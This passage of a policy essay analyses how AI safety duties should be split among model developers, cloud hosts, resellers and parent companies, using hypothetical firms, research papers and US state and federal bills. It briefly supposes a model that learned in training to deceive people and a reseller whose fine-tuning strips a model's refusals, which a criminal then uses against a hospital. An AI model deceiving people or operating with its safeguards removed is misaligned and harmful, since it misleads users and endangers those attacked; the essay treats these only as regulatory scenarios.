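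This is fairly clear about hosting, although "cloud technology" leaves room for Google to supply some of it. It is vague about training, because "based on" could describe several arrangements, and the companies didn't mention who would test the finished models for dangerous abilities. If Google trained Gemini with more than 10^26 operations, the duties would fall like this:

| Possible arrangement | Frontier developer in the US states | Provider in the EU |
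|---|---|---|
| Apple puts Gemini into Siri unchanged | Google | Google |
| Apple retrains Gemini a little | Google | Google |
| Google develops a separate large model for Apple, which markets it as its own | Google | Apple |
| Apple trains a small model on Gemini's answers | Nobody, for the small model | Apple |

In the third arrangement, Apple would be in the same position as the bank that orders a model from Alder Labs. The fourth arrangement is a common way to make a model small enough for a phone. The state laws treat the small model as new, so the computation used to train Gemini doesn't count toward its total. This is reasonable if the small model is much less capable than Gemini, but somebody should check that it is.

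However Apple's deal with Google is structured, Apple can bargain for things that someone who downloads Kimi can't. It can insist on seeing Google's test results, hearing about new jailbreaks and getting a corrected model quickly. Google can require Apple to keep the safeguards, report serious incidents and stop using a faulty version. The contract isn't public, so outsiders don't know whether either company asked for any of this.

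Apple's privacy promises limit what the two companies could agree on. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that even its own staff can't read users' requests. That means neither company can search 30 days of prompts for signs of an attack, as AWS does for Fable. Any checks would have to run automatically while the model is answering. Withdrawing a model is also slower when it is on hundreds of millions of phones, since some owners put off updates for months.

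### Whether the brand should carry the duty

The simplest rule would be to put the duties on whichever company's name is on the product. Customers know that company and will complain to it. It chose the base model, earns the money and decides when to launch. If it wants to sell in a regulator's territory, it also has to be within that regulator's reach, so New York would deal with Fir instead of Elm. EU product-liability law has long treated a company that puts its name on somebody else's product as the producer.

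Such a rule might also improve how companies choose a base model. Cursor picked Kimi K2.5 for its coding ability and efficiency. If Cursor had known it would have to answer for the model's dangerous abilities, it would have had a reason to compare models on those too.

A rule that assigns safety duties to the company whose brand is on the product may assign them to the company that understands the model least. A hospital software maker knows a lot about hospitals, but it has no staff who could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If the law required this test, the company would probably file a copy of whatever the base developer had published. Product liability is a poor comparison because it mostly requires a company to pay for harm, which takes no knowledge of how to test a model. A brand rule would also let a base developer avoid these duties by selling only under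 other companies' brands.

This objection is strong for the hospital software but weak for Cursor, which did most of the training behind Composer 2.5 and knows more than Moonshot about how the model writes code. The name on the product is the same kind of evidence in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a company that should run the tests from one that is unable to.

Any company can at least say whose model it used. If researchers found a hidden flaw in Kimi K2.5, a bank that uses Cursor's Composer would need to know that Composer was built on that model. In March 2026, the bank would have had to rely on an outsider who had inspected Cursor's traffic to find this out.

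## Matching each duty to the entity able to perform it

A company can perform a safety duty only if it has the knowledge and power to do it. Cursor knew how it had changed Kimi K2.5, AWS can see how customers use Fable on Bedrock, and SpaceX has the money to improve xAI's safety work. None of them could do the others' jobs, so it makes sense to assign each duty separately.

### Seven duties compared

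In the table, a "control rule" starts with the developer and follows control to its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies.

| Duty | Who has the information | Who has the power | Does a control rule find them? | Case that shows this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Whoever trained the version on sale | That company, plus anyone else who can launch it | Not if a customer did the last training | Cursor's Composer 2 |
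| Securing weights | Every company with a copy | The same companies | Only inside the group | AWS and Google hosting Claude |
| Publishing a framework | The developer | The developer, and any parent that approves releases | Yes | xAI and SpaceX |
| Monitoring use | Whoever operates the model | The same company | Only if the operator is in the group | AWS on Bedrock, Anthropic on Foundry |
| Reporting incidents | Whoever sees the harm, then the developer | Any of them | Partly | The hospital with the wrong doses |
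| Withdrawing a model | The developer, or a regulator | Whoever runs it, or nobody once the weights are public | Partly | Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Paying penalties | The parent, which has the group's accounts | Whoever has the money | Yes | The €120 million fine on X |

A control rule works well for penalties and frameworks, because a parent company has the group's money and often makes the final decision on a release. But it works badly for monitoring and securing weights, because the company that runs a model may be connected to its developer only by a contract.

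A rule that assigns duties by control can put the duty to test a model in the right corporate group but on the wrong company. Alder Holdings could promise to test a model, but only the lab's researchers could do the testing. The law also has to stop companies other than the lab from launching a model before its safety review. Microsoft did this in India with an early version of GPT-4.

Reporting an incident and withdrawing a model each involve two jobs. The hospital can report a wrong dose within hours, but Alder Labs may need weeks to find the cause. If the law required a single report, either the hospital would have to guess the cause or the regulator would have to wait. Anthropic could decide to withdraw Fable 5, but AWS and Google had to turn it off on their own platforms. An order to withdraw a model should bind both the company that makes the decision and the companies that run the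 model.

### Why responsibility thins out along the chain

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh examined this problem in their 2023 paper *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*. Many people may contribute to a system inside one organisation, but they all answer to the same management. In a supply chain, several organisations produce the result together and none manages the others.

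"Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains" (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) discusses four consequences of splitting an AI system across several companies. First, it is uncertain which company should answer for the outcome. Second, each company can see only a short way along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". Third, suppliers rent out AI as a service and keep running the technology their customers use, which complicates liability. Fourth, chains cross borders, so a company can put part of the work where the rules are weakest.

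*AI Supply Chains* (2025) found that explanations of a model's behaviour can become misleading as companies pass them along, and that a base developer's design choices affect the products other companies fine-tune from its model. Because components affect each other, one company's update can make another's test results out of date.

A simple calculation shows how responsibility can thin out even if nobody behaves especially badly. Suppose each company passes on 80% of the serious incidents it hears about:

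```
Hospital -> software maker -> Birch Cloud -> Alder Labs:  0.8^3  =  51%
The same chain with two more companies in it:             0.8^5  =  33%
Hospital -> Alder Labs directly:                          0.8    =  80%
```

In the longest chain, two thirds of the incidents never reach the lab. A regulator that inspected each company separately would find the same 80% record everywhere and might conclude that the system worked. The best remedy is to let the hospital report directly to the lab.

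*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, just as employers must check that a new worker may legally work, and would face penalties if they didn't.

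If the government suspended a registration, Birch, the software maker and the hospital would all find out from the same source. Hadfield suggests that a buyer's software might check the registry every time it sends the model a request, which would let a suspension quickly stop buyers from using the model. The duty on buyers would also put pressure on developers abroad, such as Elm in Singapore, whom an American regulator can hardly fine. The proposal is weaker for models that a business downloads and runs itself. Hadfield leaves open whether such a business should have to check the registry, and nobody else would see if it didn't.

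### Regulating large developers as entities

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that safety laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses.

Their case against model-based rules starts with training computation, which they consider an increasingly poor measure of danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the computation threshold in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed later that month. Computation is also hard to count. It is unclear whether repeated work should count twice when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, or whether the computation used to generate artificial training data should count at all.

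They think rules about uses are no better. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans from businesses that use AI in important decisions. Read literally, it might have applied to a small firm that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Users are also unlikely to notice that a model learned during training to deceive people.

Some risks come from the company rather than any single model. A spy might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. A lab might have a capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two could be dangerous together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a lapse in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, unlike a drug, which normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory.

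One sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would exempt small firms, and regulators could track spending more easily than training techniques.

This approach would help with two of the harder cases. Cursor updates Composer several times a day, so under a model-based law somebody has to decide when it has become a new model. Under this approach, a covered company could regularly disclose any dangerous abilities it had found, with an extra disclosure before a major change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply these disclosures to models a company is "training, storing, or deploying". Amazon almost certainly spends enough on its own models to be covered, so it would also have to disclose what it had learned about Claude on Bedrock. The state laws don't require that,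 because Amazon didn't train Claude.

The law would still not cover a cloud company that trains no models, or a person who spends $3,000 stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading developers would still create special risks and need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

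### Whether courts could stop a group from splitting its spending

A spending threshold gives a group an obvious reason to divide its budget. Suppose Alder spends $1.5 billion on AI through three companies:

```
Alder Labs      researchers          $700 million
Alder Compute   chips and power      $500 million
Alder Data      training data        $300 million
```

None of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already have ways to deal with such tricks, and that a bad-faith split would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier. They name four doctrines, and the notes in the Carnegie Endowment paper cite cases or rules for each.

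**Veil piercing** usually requires an owner who dominated a company and misused it to commit fraud or a similar injustice. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had only two cabs and the minimum insurance. Its owner, Carlton, had allegedly divided his fleet among ten such companies. New York's highest court held that this wasn't enough to make Carlton personally liable, but let the claimant amend his complaint. The court thought legislators should act if the required insurance was too low. In *In re Phillips* (2006), Colorado's Supreme Court allowed piercing in the opposite direction, which sometimes lets an owner's creditors collect from the owner's company. Both cases were about who pays a debt, which is a different question from how much a group has spent.

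**Substantive consolidation** lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of several companies, so it doesn't help against a group that can pay its bills. *In re Owens Corning* (2005) set a demanding test: either the companies ignored their separateness so thoroughly before the bankruptcy that creditors treated them as one, or their finances are now so tangled that separating them would hurt every creditor. The court refused to consolidate the companies in that case.

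**The integrated enterprise test** in labour law is a closer fit. The US Supreme Court applied it in 1965 to a radio station in Mobile, Alabama. The federal labour board took cases only from stations above a revenue threshold, and the Court counted this one together with others under the same ownership. It considered four factors:

- how far the companies' operations depend on each other
- whether they have common management
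- whether one office controls labour relations
- whether they have common owners

Affiliated companies can be treated as one enterprise without proof of fraud. An AI law could adapt the labour-law test by considering who controls decisions about model training instead of who controls labour relations. If Alder Labs' managers decide which chips Alder Compute buys and what data Alder Data collects, the three companies look like one enterprise. If Alder Compute has its own managers and sells most of its capacity to outsiders, it might count separately.

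Banking has the broadest common control test. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company controls a bank if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares, if it can choose most of the directors, or if the Federal Reserve finds that it has a controlling influence. Under Regulation Y, the Federal Reserve presumes that an investor with as little as 5% of the votes has control if its dealings with the company make up at least 10% of the company's annual revenue or expenses.

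| Doctrine | Would it add up sham subsidiaries? | Real subsidiaries? | Unrelated companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil piercing | Perhaps | No | No |
| Substantive consolidation | Only in bankruptcy | No | No |
| Integrated enterprise | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Common control in banking | Yes | Yes | No |

The reply to the splitting worry is therefore convincing about shams, if courts would apply the last two tests to AI, but less convincing about a real division of labour. The banking test could also find control too easily. Birch Cloud's 26% of the votes in Alder Labs would amount to control, and a cloud company with 5% of a lab's votes might be presumed to control it just because the lab rents so many of its chips. Several rival cloud companies could then appear to control the same lab.

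No version of these tests would help if Elm spent $600 million training a base model and Fir, an unconnected company, spent another $600 million on the same model. Neither company would reach $1 billion or be hiding anything.

For ordinary groups, legislators can avoid most of this litigation by writing the statute to count affiliates' spending, as the state laws count affiliates' revenue. The sample law has no such clause, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's conclusion mentions related entities acting in concert. The statute would still have to specify which Alder company does the testing, and it should be Alder Labs, even if Alder Compute spends more.

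### One attack under five designs

Suppose Birch Cloud resells Alder Labs' model to Hazel, a small independent software company. Hazel fine-tunes the model on Birch's servers to find security flaws and sells it under its own name. The fine-tuning removes many of the model's refusals. A criminal buys access and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, causing $40 million of damage.

All three companies made mistakes. Alder Labs knew that light fine-tuning could remove the safeguards but didn't warn anyone. Hazel has $3 million and ran no safety tests. Birch's filters flagged the criminal nine days before the attack, but Birch told nobody.

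Making one company responsible for each model is the simplest design. The regulator knows which company to contact, and that company can't blame anyone else. But no single company had all the information in this case. If Alder Labs were responsible, it would have to answer for refusals that Hazel removed and for warnings that only Birch saw. If Hazel were responsible, the hospital would recover at most $3 million and Birch would have no reason to act on its next warning. Companies could also arrange for a small company to be the responsible one, for instance by letting a customer make just enough changes to become the provider.

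**A parent that is liable for its group** couldn't escape that liability by moving its lab into a subsidiary with no money, so Alder Holdings would pay for its lab's failure to warn. Company law doesn't prevent such a rule. Pargendler (2024) argues that how far a corporation shields its owners is a policy choice that varies across areas of law, not a logical consequence of being a separate legal person. The strongest objection is that most of the companies in this chain are connected by contracts, not shares. Hazel has no parent, and Birch isn't part of Alder's group. A parent could also replace ownership with a contract by selling the lab to its staff and keeping an exclusive licence and a veto over releases. The rule would cover that arrangement only if its definition of control included contracts.

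**Joint and several liability** is best for the hospital, which could collect everything from whichever company has the money. Suppose a court puts half the blame on Hazel, 30% on Birch and 20% on Alder Labs, and the hospital sues Birch:

```
Birch pays the hospital                 $40 million
Alder Labs repays its 20% share         -$8 million
Hazel repays all it has                 -$3 million
Birch is left paying                    $29 million   (30% would be $12 million)
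```

Birch pays $17 million for somebody else's mistakes, so it would probably refuse to serve small companies or demand a veto over what they build. If liability depended on what it knew, Birch might also switch off the filters that gave it the warning. The rule also applies only after the damage, so it doesn't determine who should have tested the model.

**Duties passed on by contract** can be much more precise than a statute, and the companies can update them as soon as someone discovers a new kind of attack. Alder Labs could require Birch to report suspicious customers, and require Birch's customers to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning. Google already makes resellers of some models pass on its rules about logging and review. But enforcement is a weakness, because Birch may not want to sue a paying customer, Alder Labs may not want to sue its cloud supplier, and the hospital usually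 can't sue under either contract. Hazel could also look for a reseller that leaves the clause out.

Separate duties for each role would have given the companies three chances to prevent the attack. Alder Labs would have had to warn its customers about fine-tuning, Hazel to test its version, and Birch to act on the alert, all without needing another company's permission.

California's vetoed SB 1047 partly matched duties to the entities able to perform them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the bill would have put obligations on developers, auditors and the operators of computing clusters, who would have had to check who their customers were. It would also have required a way to shut down models and their derivatives. Later state laws dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing companies. CSIS notes that EU legislators never seriously considered such duties.

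The strongest objection to separate duties is that every company can do its part and still leave a risk that nobody was responsible for finding. Small companies like Hazel would also have to pay for tests they may not know how to run. Companies would probably try to evade their duties by disputing who holds which role. Birch could call itself a mere host and claim that Hazel operates the model, while Hazel claims that Birch does. Lawmakers can limit this by defining each role by what a company can do, such as read the logs or turn the model off.

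Separate duties are the best of the five for preventing the attack, because they require every company that could have stopped it to act. They do less for the hospital afterwards, since Hazel still has only $3 million. Requiring companies that sell modified models to carry insurance would help, as would making parent companies pay their subsidiaries' fines.

### What the federal proposals say about affiliates

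Most 2026 federal proposals focus on the developer. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) described a draft circulating in June that would not directly cover most companies that deploy AI. The draft Great American AI Act largely follows the state laws' definitions and would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

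A Senate draft from Marsha Blackburn would put a duty of care on AI developers, Biometric Update reported in March. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models. If "AI firms" included resellers and cloud companies, a court could ask what each company in the chain should reasonably have done.

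The advocacy group ARI published its own blueprint in August. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover a developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Its safety standards would apply whoever uses the model, so a group couldn't avoid them by keeping a model among sister companies. But the spending test has no affiliate clause. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one training run at the threshold would cost:

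```
10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600)  =  about 69 million chip-hours
69 million × $2              =  about $139 million
```

If Alder Compute paid that bill and let Alder Labs use the chips for free, the lab could argue that it had spent less than $100 million, and Alder Compute could argue that it hadn't trained anything.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts affiliates. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, which went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then.

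The bill combines the state laws' computing threshold with a spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's. A large frontier developer, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to research spending would spare smaller innovators.

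The definition of an affiliate has a strange gap. The state laws cover control "directly or indirectly" through intermediaries, but the federal bill mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that would include a grandparent and leave out a parent:

| Company | How it controls the lab | Affiliate on a literal reading? |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Through X.AI Holdings, which controls xAI | Yes |
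| X.AI Holdings | Directly | No |
| Alder Holdings | Directly, with 60% of Alder Labs | No |

This is probably a drafting mistake. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) refers simply to a developer's affiliates, and there is no obvious reason to exclude direct parents. A court might well read the missing words into the definition. But a group close to the threshold could try to exploit the gap by removing the holding company between the parent and the lab. Congress could close the gap by adding "directly or".

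The bill is much stronger on withdrawing a model. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone else who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them in the suspended activity. That should cover AWS and Google if they kept running a model that the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend. It would also cover a direct parent that joined in, even if it wasn't technically an affiliate.

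A violation could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully directs one could go to prison for up to ten years. The lab's separate legal personality therefore would not protect an Alder Holdings executive who told the lab to ignore an order.

An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model, including Hazel's. The hospital's $40 million loss wouldn't justify an order, because the bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The danger of a much larger attack might justify one. If an order were issued, Hazel would probably have to stop selling its version through Birch. But if Hazel had downloaded open weights and worked alone, the order would apply to its model, but it's unclear whether it would bind Hazel itself.

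The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. The office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Only for this restriction on states, the bill defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or *owns* a model, unless the company only deploys it, but the federal duties fall on companies that have trained one. If Cedar bought Alder Labs' model outright and did no further training, it would have none of the federal developer's duties, and no state could require it to report an incident as the model's owner.
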